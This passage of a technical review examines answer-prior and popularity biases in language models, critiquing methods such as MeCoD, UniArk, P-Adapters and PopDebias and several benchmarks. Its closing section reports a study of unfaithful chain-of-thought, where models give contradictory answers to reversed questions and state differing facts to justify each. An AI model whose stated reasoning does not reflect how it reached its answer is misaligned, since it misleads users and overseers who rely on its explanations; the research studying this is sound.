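L_fact is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. H is the sum of −p log p over the selected answers in the masked query, so subtracting it favours an even prior. L_contrast handles step 4. If h is the vector at the blank, g the vector of the correct answer and b that of another selected answer, it is:

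- L_contrast = −log [ e^(sim(h,g)/τ) / (e^(sim(h,g)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(h,b)/τ)) ], summed over b

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them.

Wang and colleagues then removed one term at a time, using BERT-base and P-tuning.

| Version | P@1 on LAMA | Entropy of the top ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| P-tuning | 49.41 | 1.754 |
| MeCoD | 50.44 | 2.141 |
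| MeCoD without the entropy term | 50.30 | 1.808 |
| MeCoD without the contrastive term | 50.32 | 2.212 |

The MeCoD paper concludes that reducing the bias improves accuracy. But without the entropy term, the prior is almost as uneven as before, and the method still keeps 0.89 of its 1.03-point gain. Removing the contrastive term instead lowers accuracy just as little. Most of the gain may therefore come from something both reduced versions share, such as extra training, since MeCoD starts from prompts that ordinary P-tuning has already fitted. A run that continued P-tuning without either new term would test this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

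The results on the balanced WIKI-UNI are better evidence. MeCoD gains 0.6 to 1.7 points there. Subtracting the template's vector raised OptiPrompt's score with BERT-base by 2.6 points on the same test set, though with typed querying.

A high entropy can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues give the example of Douglas Adams's native language, for which prefix-tuning answers "French" and MeCoD correctly answers "English". In the masked query, MeCoD moves French, Russian and English from ranks 1, 2 and 5 to ranks 257, 213 and 279. The scores of the three languages become more alike, but more than 200 other words, most of them probably not languages, now rank above all three. The entropy covers only the top ten words, so in this case it does not measure how evenly the model treats the main candidates.

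MeCoD's selector may be part of the problem. Yang's (2023) master's thesis, *A Unified Adapted-based Framework towards Unbiased and Robust Factual Knowledge Extraction*, which led to UniArk, reimplemented MeCoD and found that the selector picks only a tiny part of the relevant answers. The contrastive term may encourage this, since it falls to zero if the selector picks nothing to move away from.

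### UniArk

UniArk, the method of Yang and colleagues, tries to correct both biases by training adapters. An adapter takes the vector h that one of the model's layers produces, compresses it, expands it again and adds the result to the original:

- new h = GELU(h W_d) W_u + h

W_d and W_u are trainable matrices, and GELU is a standard non-linear function. In BERT-large, each adapter compresses 1,024 numbers to 256. Each relation gets its own set of 24 adapters, one per layer. Each set has about 12.6 million trainable weights, just under 4 percent of the model's size.

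UniArk uses an entropy term like MeCoD's to even out the answer prior. It replaces MeCoD's selector with a simple rule that takes the top answers to the masked query (300 for BERT in the thesis) and leaves out words such as "and". The published version also applies the term to queries with the object masked, so that the model does not favour particular subjects. This follows from the decomposition that treats P(s|t) as a bias, although P(s|t) can't change the order of the answers to a single query. Yang and colleagues did not test the two uses of the term separately.

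For template prior bias, UniArk asks each question three times: as it stands, after "It is true that" and after "It is false that". With L for the score (logit) of an answer, the thesis combines them as follows:

- score(o) = L(o | plain) + λ [L(o | true) − L(o | false)]

The thesis sets λ to 0.5, and the paper uses weights of equal size and opposite sign for the two added versions.

The published paper by Yang and colleagues seems to contain two sign errors. Minimising the entropy loss as printed would lower the entropy and strengthen the preferences. Yang's thesis subtracts the entropy from the total loss, which has the intended effect. The paper's appendix also gives the "true" version a weight of −1 and the "false" version a weight of 1, the reverse of the formula in the thesis.

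The combination doesn't follow from the theory behind it. Yang and colleagues describe it as a weighted average that reduces the influence of P(t), but a template's probability can't be negative, so the decomposition can't account for subtracting the "false" version. The combination also doesn't remove a preference that all three versions share. If each version adds the same amount to the score of "English", the amounts from the two added versions cancel, and the original preference remains.

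It also relies on the model interpreting "false" correctly. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier findings that models of this kind often fail to give different answers to "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". If a model ignores the added words, the "true" and "false" scores nearly cancel and the combination has little effect. Training can change this because the loss applies to the combined score, so it raises the correct answer's score in the plain and "true" versions and lowers it in the "false" one. The adapters are therefore trained on each fact in more than one wording, which may be the real reason the method helps.

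### UniArk's results

Yang and colleagues trained each model on LAMA's own templates and then tested it on those templates and on the unfamiliar wordings of ParaRel and ParaTrex. They report macro-F1, which weights all answers equally. The table shows the results for BERT-large. The hitting rate is the accuracy on queries without a subject.

| Method | LAMA F1 | ParaRel F1 | ParaTrex F1 | Hitting rate (%) |
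|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.68 | 16.00 | 14.21 | 4.19 |
| Adapters | 32.10 | 27.34 | 24.69 | 12.77 |
| Adapters with MeCoD's losses | 31.79 | 27.58 | 25.64 | 0.13 |
| UniArk | 32.14 | 28.48 | 27.99 | 0.04 |
| Full fine-tuning | 30.85 | 29.27 | 28.50 | 13.11 |

UniArk scores 3.3 points higher than plain adapters on ParaTrex and 1.1 points higher on ParaRel, and almost the same on LAMA's own templates. Consistency rises from 53.4 to 62.9 percent on ParaTrex and from 65.2 to 71.3 on ParaRel. The gains on paraphrases are statistically significant across relations and across three runs with different random seeds. RoBERTa-large improves less, with consistency rising from 55.2 to 59.0 percent on ParaTrex and from 60.4 to 63.4 on ParaRel.

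Only part of this gain in consistency comes from the model repeating the same wrong answer. In BERT-large, the share of ParaTrex pairs in which both answers are correct rose from 39.1 to 44.7 percent. That accounts for 5.6 of the 9.5 percentage points gained, and pairs with matching wrong answers account for the other 3.9.

Part of UniArk's improvement comes from giving the right kind of answer more often. The models could answer with any word, and when asked for an official language, the plain adapters answered "It" in 7.4 percent of cases, compared with 1.2 percent for UniArk. Typed querying would have ruled out "It" for both.

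### Which part of UniArk helps?

Yang and colleagues also tested the entropy term and the true/false versions separately on BERT-large. In their table, the row for adapters with neither part seems to contain a mistake, because its hitting rate (16.9), divergence (3.4) and consistency figures (55.2 and 60.4) are those of RoBERTa-large in the main results. Yang's thesis confirms that BERT-large's consistency with plain adapters was 53.4 and 65.2. The table below uses the BERT-large figures.

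| Added to the adapters | ParaTrex F1 | ParaRel F1 | Hitting rate (%) | ParaTrex consistency | ParaRel consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.7 | 27.3 | 12.8 | 53.4 | 65.2 |
| Entropy term | 25.3 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 66.3 |
| True/false versions | 26.9 | 28.4 | 13.2 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Both | 28.0 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 71.3 |

This correction changes one of the paper's conclusions, that each part helps with both biases, which Yang and colleagues call a synergy. With the printed row, the true/false versions seem to lower the hitting rate from 16.9 to 13.2, but with the corrected row the rate goes from 12.8 to 13.2, so they do not reduce object likelihood bias. The entropy term raises consistency a little, but the two parts together raise it slightly less than the sum of their separate gains.

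Most of the benefit comes from the true/false versions. The entropy term alone reduces the hitting rate to zero, and it adds 0.6 points of F1 on ParaTrex and nothing on ParaRel. When the true/false versions are also used, it adds 1.1 points on ParaTrex. The table doesn't make clear whether those versions help because the model trains on three wordings or because it combines three predictions when it answers.

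### Does the training remove the preference?

MeCoD and UniArk both train the model not to favor any answer when the query's subject is masked, then measure the remaining bias with the same kind of query. A good result shows that the training worked on subject-masked queries, but the model may still favor certain answers when the query names a real subject.

The entropy term penalises a preference for common answers only when the subject is masked. The training facts still have an uneven mix of answers, so the ordinary loss continues to reward this preference whenever a subject is present. A network can easily learn to treat the mask token as a special case, losing the preference when the subject is masked but keeping it otherwise.

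UniArk's figures suggest that something like this happened. With a perfectly even prior over 50 possible answers, a random choice among them would be right about 2 percent of the time. UniArk's hitting rate is 0.04 percent, which suggests that the top answer to the masked query is often not one of the test's answers. The divergence between the answers with and without a subject also supports this. If the masked query spread its probability evenly over 300 words that included all the model's usual answers, the divergence could not exceed 8.2, even with base-2 logarithms. UniArk's is 11.66, so the masked query must give many of the usual answers far less than an even share.

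The official language of Sorengo, the example from the beginning, shows the kind of bias that may remain after training. Before training, the model answers "Portuguese". After training with UniArk, it correctly answers "Italian" with a score of 0.1213, followed by "Finnish" (0.1152) and "Swedish" (0.1125), which are strange alternatives for a Swiss municipality. Several of the paper's other examples for this relation are places in Finland, so the training facts probably include many Finnish places. The model seems to have learned to prefer Finland's two official languages, though neither is among the top three answers when the subject is masked.

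Further training also changes accuracy less than one would expect. Subtracting the prior at inference lowered OptiPrompt's accuracy on LAMA by 15.6 points with BERT-base, because common answers are often correct on that dataset. In Yang's thesis, adding the entropy term to BERT-large's adapters cut the hitting rate from 14.2 to 0.14 percent, but P@1 on LAMA fell only from 54.60 to 54.48. On data from LM-KBC, a 2022 competition in extracting facts from language models, the thesis version of UniArk cut RoBERTa-large's hitting rate from 47.4 to 6.7 percent, while accuracy fell only from 61.0 to 60.7. It seems more likely that the models' answers about real subjects changed very little than that training replaced lucky guesses with real recall in almost exactly equal numbers.

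Testing UniArk on WIKI-UNI would help settle this, as would replacing the subject with an invented name instead of the mask token used in training.

Yang and colleagues hypothesise that removing both biases can be the key to good performance on unfamiliar wordings, but the results of full fine-tuning are further evidence against this. Full fine-tuning scores higher than UniArk on both sets of paraphrases, even though its hitting rate is much higher, at 13.11 percent. With RoBERTa-large, its lead is larger on ParaTrex (25.05 to 23.68) and about the same on ParaRel (25.53 to 24.70), again with a much higher hitting rate. Debiasing is evidently not necessary for generalising to new wordings, though it may still help when only a small part of the model is trainable, and it might improve a fully fine-tuned model too.

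### Training for consistency

A more direct way to make paraphrases agree is to penalise disagreement. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT-base in the study that introduced ParaRel. For every pair of templates, they calculated the KL divergence in both directions between the model's two sets of probabilities for the candidate answers, and added up the results. They combined this consistency loss with ordinary masked-word training on the same sentences. They trained the model on only three relations and tested it on 25 others.

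| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Right with every template |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Masked words and consistency | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Masked words only | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Consistency only | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |

Almost half of the 5.8-point gain in consistency came from the ordinary training, perhaps because it adapts the model to short factual sentences. But the model did no better than ordinary BERT on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, even when the questions were paraphrased.

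The last row shows how training for consistency alone can make object likelihood bias worse. The loss is zero whenever the model gives the same probabilities for every template, and the easiest way to achieve this is to ignore the input. The model's answers then depend only on its prior.

The same thing happened to a recent model that answers questions about medical images. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, after training with only a consistency loss, the model answered "Yes" to every question regardless of the image, and its accuracy fell to chance. The researchers then added a term that rewards correct answers.

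Training on paraphrases added little to UniArk. When Yang and colleagues included a similar loss with one, two or five extra templates, consistency rose by at most 0.6 points. In Yang's thesis, where the adapters already had the entropy term, a loss based on two paraphrases raised consistency on ParaTrex's training templates from 56.0 to 56.7 percent. The true/false versions raised it to 62.3 percent. Yang and colleagues take the small gains to mean that their method works as well as training on paraphrases. The gains may also have been small because this particular loss had a small weight and used few templates.

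### P-Adapters

Newman, Choubey and Rajani (2021), in *P-Adapters*, left the model's weights alone and trained a small network to translate the user's wording. BERT-base completes "The capital of Canada is ___" with "Ottawa" but "Canada, which has the capital city ___" with "Winnipeg". A P-Adapter sits between the layer that turns words into vectors and the rest of the model. It receives the vectors for the user's sentence and produces new ones that should lead to the correct answer. (Despite the name, it differs from UniArk's adapters, which sit inside the model's layers.)

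"P-Adapters: Robustly Extracting Factual Information from Language Models with Diverse Prompts" trains small adapters that change a prompt's word vectors before the language model processes them. The training uses half of the collected templates, which average 81.4 per relation. One version of the adapter rewrites all the vectors, another puts nine new ones in front of the original sentence, and a third keeps only the vectors for the subject and the blank and replaces the rest. Compared with the plain sentences, P-Adapters raised precision by 12 to 26 points and consistency by 36 to 50 points.

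For comparison, Newman and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of the 41 relations a sentence expresses and then used a single P-tuning prompt for that relation. If the classifier is always right, consistency is 100 percent because every paraphrase becomes the same input. The language model is as sensitive to wording as before, but it no longer receives the user's wording. The method works only for those 41 relations, and the subject of each sentence must also be marked.

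These methods don't deal with object likelihood bias. The training facts had a mix of answers similar to LAMA's. When Newman and colleagues tested new conditions, WIKI-UNI's balanced answers were harder than unfamiliar templates or typing errors. They also found that giving the model access to the subject's original vector mattered most, which suggests that P-Adapters don't work just by learning each relation's usual answers.

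### Finding knowledge or adding it

A model that scores higher after training on facts may have become better at recalling what it learned in pre-training, or it may have learned something new. The training facts leave out the test facts, but a model can still learn from them which answers are possible and which are common. Zhong and colleagues showed with their random-weight networks that training even OptiPrompt's few vectors can be enough to learn these patterns. UniArk's adapters have millions of weights per relation and could learn much more, so the same check would be useful for them.

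Kang and Choi fine-tuned left-to-right models on 70 percent of LAMA's facts and tested them on the rest. All but the smallest memorised most of the training facts. Before fine-tuning, restricting the models to a list of possible answers raised their scores considerably. Afterwards it made little difference, which suggests that the models had learned the lists. Part of the gain on new facts therefore comes from knowing what kind of answer to give.

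They also tried undersampling based on the pre-training text instead of how often each answer appears in the training facts. For each relation, they removed 10, 30 or 50 percent of the training facts, starting with those whose answer appears in the largest share of the documents that mention the subject. Compared with removing half the facts at random, removing half in this way helped GPT-J memorise the rare facts in the training set but made it worse at the common ones. It made almost no difference on the test facts, where rare facts remained just as hard to recall, so the training had taught the model particular facts rather than a better way of recalling others.

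By this standard, the consistency training of Elazar and colleagues has the most convincing design, because its test relations are absent from the training data. The model can't have learned the usual answers for those relations during the extra training, so the 1.8-point gain in accuracy more plausibly reflects better recall. That gain is much smaller than the gains from training on each relation separately.

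Training on stated facts may generalise poorly because, as Zhang and colleagues found, models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact itself. This was enough for their models to answer simple questions but not to reason with the fact. Text that implies a fact without stating it worked better, as did a training step that makes the model forget which words appear together. UniArk trains on sentences that each state a single fact outright, which is the kind of text that worked less well.

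## Answer preferences in newer models and other question formats

The debiasing experiments described so far mostly trained small models to fill in blanks, but testers usually put questions to newer, instruction-trained models. The direct equivalent of the answer prior for these models is how likely they are to give a particular answer when the question doesn't name the subject, as in "In which city was this person born?" The studies below measure related preferences in models ranging from under a billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.7. The results may not carry over to the stronger models that now exist.

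### Preferences when any answer will do

*The One-Word Census* (2026) uses prompts that are close to subject-masked queries for chat models. It reports one-word answers from 105 models asked to name a member of a category, such as a vegetable. In the median category, 58 percent of the answers were the same word.

Word frequency alone does not explain these favourites. The top answer made up 63 percent of answers on average, compared with the 12 percent expected if the models had chosen among the words they produced in proportion to how common each is in text. The top answer was also the most common word in only 14 of 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more common than "carrot", but only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers were "potato".

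A shared favourite does no harm when every vegetable is a correct answer. But the result shows that instruction-trained models can have very uneven preferences when the prompt leaves the answer open, and that word frequency predicts those preferences poorly.

### When common words override a computed answer

A prior does more damage if it displaces an answer that the model has already worked out. In April 2025, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, looked for this in the instruction-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the study of co-occurrence.) They used three tasks:

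- counting the letters in a row of identical letters
- decoding a word in which every letter has moved along the alphabet
- forming an acronym from the first letters of several words

The model's wrong answers tended to be common ones. When counting, it favoured multiples of ten and got most other lengths wrong every time. In one cipher, it decoded each of the seven letters of "infidel" correctly but then gave the answer as "infield".

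To measure the prior, they asked the model to guess the decoded word before it had seen the coded one. They then fed the vectors from each of the 32 layers directly into the output layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer at that point. For most layers, this answer matched the prior on either nearly every question or almost none.

They tried two remedies: adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, and light fine-tuning on 2,000 to 8,000 examples. The table shows accuracy in percent.

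| | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| With the added instruction | 49.2 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 37.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Best single layer fine-tuned | 72.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

The instruction contains no information about the answer, so the gains in counting and acronyms suggest that the model could already do more than it showed. The instruction barely helped with the cipher.

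Fine-tuning needs a stricter test because the model might just learn which answers to expect. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the data so that no answer token in the validation set, such as 43, is also an answer in the training set. The split made a difference when they trained a small separate network to read answers from the model's internal vectors. That network did well on a random split but fell to 0 percent when the answers were new.

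The split rules out memorised answers, but the model can still learn the procedure, since practice decoding some words helps it decode others. Zhang and colleagues accept that fine-tuning teaches some of the skill, but point out that it helped less on two tasks where they expected the prior to have little influence: multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters.

None of this tests fact recall, because the prompt contains everything needed to find the answer. Any pull towards common words is therefore an error, whereas guessing a common birthplace can be sensible when the real one is unknown. The experiment shows that a prior can override information the model has, but not how often this happens with facts. The same kind of split would still be useful in debiasing research. If a method trained on LAMA's relations also worked for answers that never appeared in training,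 its gains could not come from learning the list of answers.

### Does the pull of common words weaken with size?

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured how strongly models rely on overall word frequency. (They are not the team behind P-tuning.) They studied Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In each family, a single direction in the space of the model's final vectors encodes how common every token is in text. This lets them write the model's prediction for a token w as:

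- P(w | context) ∝ u(w)^λ × L(w)

Here u(w) is the token's share of all text, L(w) is the part that depends on the context, and λ is the model's weight on frequency. Frequency has no effect when λ = 0, and a negative λ favours rarer words.

On Wikipedia articles, λ was high in the first few words and fell as the context grew. Larger models generally settled at lower values, and 12 of 13 variants with extra training in reasoning or mathematics had significantly lower values than the models they came from. Cutting λ to 65 percent of its usual value removed 14.3 percent of the errors that Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters made on school maths problems. The model already got 87.7 percent right, so its accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. Only two of nine models had statistically significant gains.

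Zhang and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. When they removed a word-frequency direction from Llama 3, accuracy rose to 19.8 percent on counting but fell to 6.7 percent on acronyms.

The trend with size is encouraging, but u(w) differs from the answer prior. For example, "the" is far more common than "London" but is a poor answer to a question about a birthplace. Liu and colleagues also measured the trend late in long passages, where λ is lowest, whereas a factual question is often a single short sentence.

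### Open questions about facts

The closest match to LAMA among these newer tests is a set of 2,256 questions that Rana (2026) built from Wikidata for *The Shape of Wisdom*. The questions have only 62 possible answers (countries, cities, languages and sports), so each answer is correct for many subjects. Rana tested four instruction-trained models on them, both as open questions, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?", and as multiple-choice questions with four options.

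| Model | Correct, open questions (%) | Wrong answers put right with options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 63 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 58 | 54 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 67 | 52 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 48 | 6 |

An answer counts as corrected only if the model picks the correct option in at least three of four orders. Blind guessing would achieve this about 5 percent of the time, so the smallest model's 6 percent is barely above chance. A model that picked one option at random and kept to it in every order would be right in a quarter of cases, and the three larger models do much better than that.

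These models therefore have some information about many of the facts they get wrong. An answer prior could hide this information. For example, a model might answer "France" to an open question because its prior favours France, yet choose Argentina when it is listed as an option. However, options also help a model that has only partial information about a fact, and they help more if they leave out its most likely wrong answer. Rana did not measure the prior. The question set would suit such a test because its answers recur. One could ask each question without the subject and check whether the favoured answers are also the common mistakes.

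How often an answer appears in the training text still matters when models answer open-ended questions. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model called nanochat is more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers are frequent in its training text as on questions whose answers are rare.

### Do models choose famous wrong options?

In multiple-choice tests, object likelihood bias would show up as a preference for some options because of what they name. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* that models prefer famous names even when those names are wrong answers. Their benchmark, PopMCQ, has 12,210 questions from four existing datasets. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers measured how famous each answer is by its Wikipedia page views. They then built six versions of every question. The first five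 have the same correct answer but different wrong options, and the last makes "None of the above" correct.

The tests covered 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma, Phi and other families. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after a correction called PopDebias.

| Version | Wrong options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5 | 49.6 |
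| Popular trap | The three most famous, all more famous than the correct answer | 43.8 | 75.8 |
| Gradient | Three of decreasing fame, all more famous than the correct answer | 42.4 | 64.5 |
| Direct contest | The most famous and two of medium fame | 40.1 | 55.9 |
| Reverse control | Three less famous than the correct answer | 43.3 | 45.8 |
| None of the above | The most famous and two of the least famous | 14.5 | 25.9 |

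Abdallah and colleagues' main evidence comes from the trap. There, the chosen option was more famous than the correct one in 99.8 percent of the errors they checked, and the correlation between answering correctly and choosing a famous option was about −0.86 on MuSiQue, one of the four datasets.

The design of the trap produces both results by itself. The correct option is always the least famous, so every error must go to a more famous one, and a program that always chose the least famous option would score 100 percent. A random guesser would also show a strong negative correlation. If correct options always had lower fame scores than the wrong ones chosen, and no scores were tied, the rank correlation would depend only on the accuracy a:

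- correlation = −√(3a(1 − a))

This formula gives −0.75 for random guessing and −0.86 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which gets 45.5 percent right on MuSiQue. The reported figure for that model is −0.868. The formula is only approximate, because fame scores overlap between questions and some are probably tied, but it leaves little of that figure for a preference to explain.

The paper's headline figure, that models choose popular but wrong answers 66 percent of the time, comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on MuSiQue. It counts choices of either of the two most famous options out of four. The model got 68.9 percent of the questions wrong, so the figure is almost the same as its error rate.

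### Comparing accuracy instead

On EntityQuestions, by far the largest of the four datasets, all 22 models do better in the trap than in the baseline, though they should do worse if fame led them to wrong answers. On MuSiQue, Llama 3 scores 44.9 percent in the baseline, 45.5 percent in the trap and 44.9 percent in the reverse control.

Abdallah and colleagues suggest that world-famous names are sometimes easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. This is plausible, and it means that equal accuracy doesn't prove there is no bias towards famous names, since easier wrong options could offset it. In the direct contest, accuracy is 2.4 points below the baseline, which may be a sign of such a bias.

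The reverse control is less useful than it looks because the benchmark substitutes the baseline version when a question lacks enough obscure wrong answers, which probably happens often. On MuSiQue, the chosen option is on average slightly more famous than the correct one (by 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1), which would be impossible if the correct option were always the most famous.

Abdallah and colleagues also point out that about 29 percent of the errors in the trap turn into correct answers in the reverse control. These make up 16.4 percent of all answers, averaged over the four datasets. But average accuracy is half a point lower in the control, so slightly more answers, about 16.9 percent, must go from right to wrong.

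In another check, five models first answered MuSiQue's questions without options. On the questions they got right, they chose the correct option in the trap only 52 percent of the time. This is the reverse of Rana's finding, so a right answer in one format does not guarantee a right answer in the other. The check doesn't include the models' accuracy on the same questions with the baseline options, so it can't show that fame caused the errors.

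The fairest evidence comes from the version where "None of the above" is correct, because all three names are then wrong. Models chose the most famous name 34 percent of the time and the correct option 11 percent. The other two names made up the remaining 55 percent, so they averaged 27.5 percent each. This suggests a modest preference for famous names, unless those names were also more plausible.

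For a few commercial models, PopMCQ does report the expected drop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls from 65.1 percent in the baseline to 58.7 in the trap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 62.8 to 55.4. These would be the best figures in favour of the claim, but they don't fit the paper's own definitions. A "high-popularity" choice is one of the two most famous of the four options, a definition the appendix repeats. In the trap the correct option is the least famous, so accuracy and the share of high-popularity choices can't add up to more than 100 percent. For Claude they add up to 109.2 (58.7 and 50.5) and for Gemini to 107.5 (55.4 and 52.1). Until someone explains the discrepancy, these figures are not good evidence about stronger models.

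### What PopDebias corrects

PopDebias reduces the probability of famous options in three steps:

1. Estimate a strength b for the question. A small regression predicts how much more famous the model's choice is than the correct answer, using the fame of the options, the fame and fame rank of the model's choice, and the model's confidence.
2. Multiply the probability of each option by 1 − b × (its fame ÷ the highest fame among the options), then rescale.
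3. Move all the probabilities towards an even split, which lowers the model's confidence but does not change the order of the options.

In the paper's worked example, the model gives 0.40 to an option with a fame of 0.92 and 0.20 to the correct option, which has a fame of 0.35. With b = 0.732, the products are 0.107 and 0.144, so the correct option ranks first.

Across the eight models plotted in the paper, the average gain is 27.6 points in the trap and 2.2 in the reverse control. The appendix gives two different figures for the trap gain across all 22 models, 31.9 and 24.7 points. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the method corrects the model only where popularity and truth conflict.

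But any method that favours obscure options will do well in the trap. The correction raises Falcon-7B's score from 26.5 percent, which is close to guessing, to 76.2 percent. It is hard to believe that the model already knew the answers to half the questions and missed them only because other options were more famous. The correction more likely benefits from the test's design, and it scores lower than the simple rule of always choosing the least famous option.

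The regression may also learn the design directly, because fame rank is one of its inputs and, in the trap, the model's choice is right exactly when it ranks last in fame. Abdallah and colleagues fit the regression on a small set of questions with known answers, 10 percent by default, but do not say which versions those questions come from.

Even the 7-point gain in the baseline is hard to interpret, since the correct answers in all four datasets tend to be obscure. A fair test would follow WIKI-UNI in balancing the answers, so that the correct option ranked first, second, third and last in fame equally often. Unlike the corrections described earlier, such as contextual calibration, PopDebias relies on Wikipedia page views and never measures the model's answer preferences without the question.

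### Preferences for option letters

A model may also favour an option because of its letter, regardless of what the option says. This is easier to judge than a preference for London, because testers can place the correct answer under each letter equally often, so any preference for one letter is an error.

It is also easier to measure, because the tester can move the options around. PriDe, a method that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this to estimate the preference and remove it. It treats the probability of a letter as the product of a preference for the letter and a belief about the option beside it. With π for the preference and φ for the belief:

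- log P(letter) = log π(letter) + log φ(option) + a constant for that order

If every option appears equally often beside every letter, the average of log φ is the same for all letters, so any difference between the letters' average log probabilities comes from π.

Abdallah and colleagues tried PriDe on the trap for four models, and it changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.9 points. They count this in favour of PopDebias. However, PopMCQ already shuffles its options, and PriDe has no information about fame, so it could not have used the trap's design even if it removed letter preferences perfectly.

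Recent models differ widely in how strongly they favour certain letters. In *CARTE* (2026), Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues tested 32 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on 3,132 questions about the regions of France. Each question has five options, one of which is always "I don't know". They measured bias as the share of answers that would have to change for the model to choose each letter as often as it is correct:

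| Model | Accuracy (%) | Letter bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 67.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 71.9 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, without instruction training | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| Luciole, 1 billion | 42.4 | 43.3 |

Luciole, a French model, chose B for 55 percent of the questions, although B was correct for only 21 percent. Gemma 4 E2B chose A for 59 percent. One solved example in the prompt cut Gemma's bias to 11.2 points and raised its accuracy to 54.2 percent, though the example also makes the task clearer. Among the better models, less bias doesn't always mean more knowledge, since Qwen3.5 is more biased than Llama 3.1 but more accurate.

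Almeida Carneiro and colleagues did not report letter preferences for the commercial models they tested. But a high score limits how large such a preference can be, because only wrong answers can make the chosen letters differ from the correct ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 95.2 percent right on average, so its bias toward particular letters, or any other answer preference, can't exceed 4.8 points. An earlier model from the same family wrote the questions, which may have raised its score.

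### Preferences for yes or no

Yes-or-no questions have the same problem in a simpler form. Hasan, Greff and Grissom tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might" in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026). In one prompt, they told the models that Savir might be at the party and asked whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. The correct answer is "No". They also asked negated versions, such as "Is it false that...?", which reverse the correct answer.

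The main measure is the lower of two accuracies, one for questions where "Yes" is correct and one for questions where "No" is correct. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores 50 percent. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50 percent. The table shows five of the models, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Valid, plain (Yes) | Invalid, plain (No) | Valid, negated (No) | Invalid, negated (Yes) | Lower accuracy |
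|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 97.7 | 98.0 | 76.1 | 37.2 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 49.1 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 76.2 | 24.8 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 88.7 | 71.0 | 23.9 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 99.7 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 87.8 | 9.5 |

The smallest Qwen3 model answers "Yes" to almost every question. Other models lean towards "No", so the models have no general tendency to agree with the questioner.

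Hasan and colleagues conclude that models answer from a fixed bias rather than the logic. Their conclusion fits the smallest Qwen3 but not Claude Opus 4.7, which distinguishes valid from invalid inferences well when the question is plain. When the question is negated, Opus answers "No" about three quarters of the time, whether or not that is correct. Its preference depends on the wording of the question, just as BERT's answer prior depended on the template.

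Some of the negated wordings are also ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Yes" to 23.5 percent of questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" but to 84.5 percent of those with "not correct" or "not valid". People often ask "Is it not correct that...?" when they expect agreement, so "Yes" is a reasonable reply that the scoring counts as wrong.

These questions test inference from a stated premise rather than knowledge of facts. Hasan and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results may not reflect how people normally use the models.

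Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, covered both gaps. They asked 15 instruction-trained models to compare facts, such as the release dates of two films, and to reason before answering. Each question came with its reverse, as in "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", so a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong on one of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, said "No" 99 percent of the time when asked if the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and 63 percent of the time when asked the reverse.

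They collected ten answers to every question and counted a pair as biased only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards "Yes" or "No" across all questions with that wording, and the question it answered less accurately had to be the one whose correct answer went against this lean. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49 percent met these conditions for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

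Instruction training doesn't seem to be the main source of the preference. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, without such training, had a higher rate (3.25 percent) than the instruction-trained Llama 3.3 of the same size (2.09 percent). The models' internal vectors also partly revealed the preference before the reasoning began.

A changed answer may still have another cause. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a different wording could lead the model to recall different facts. In some pairs, the model gave different release dates for the same film, each supporting the answer it then gave. The researchers' method needs only the text of the replies, so testers can also use it on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.
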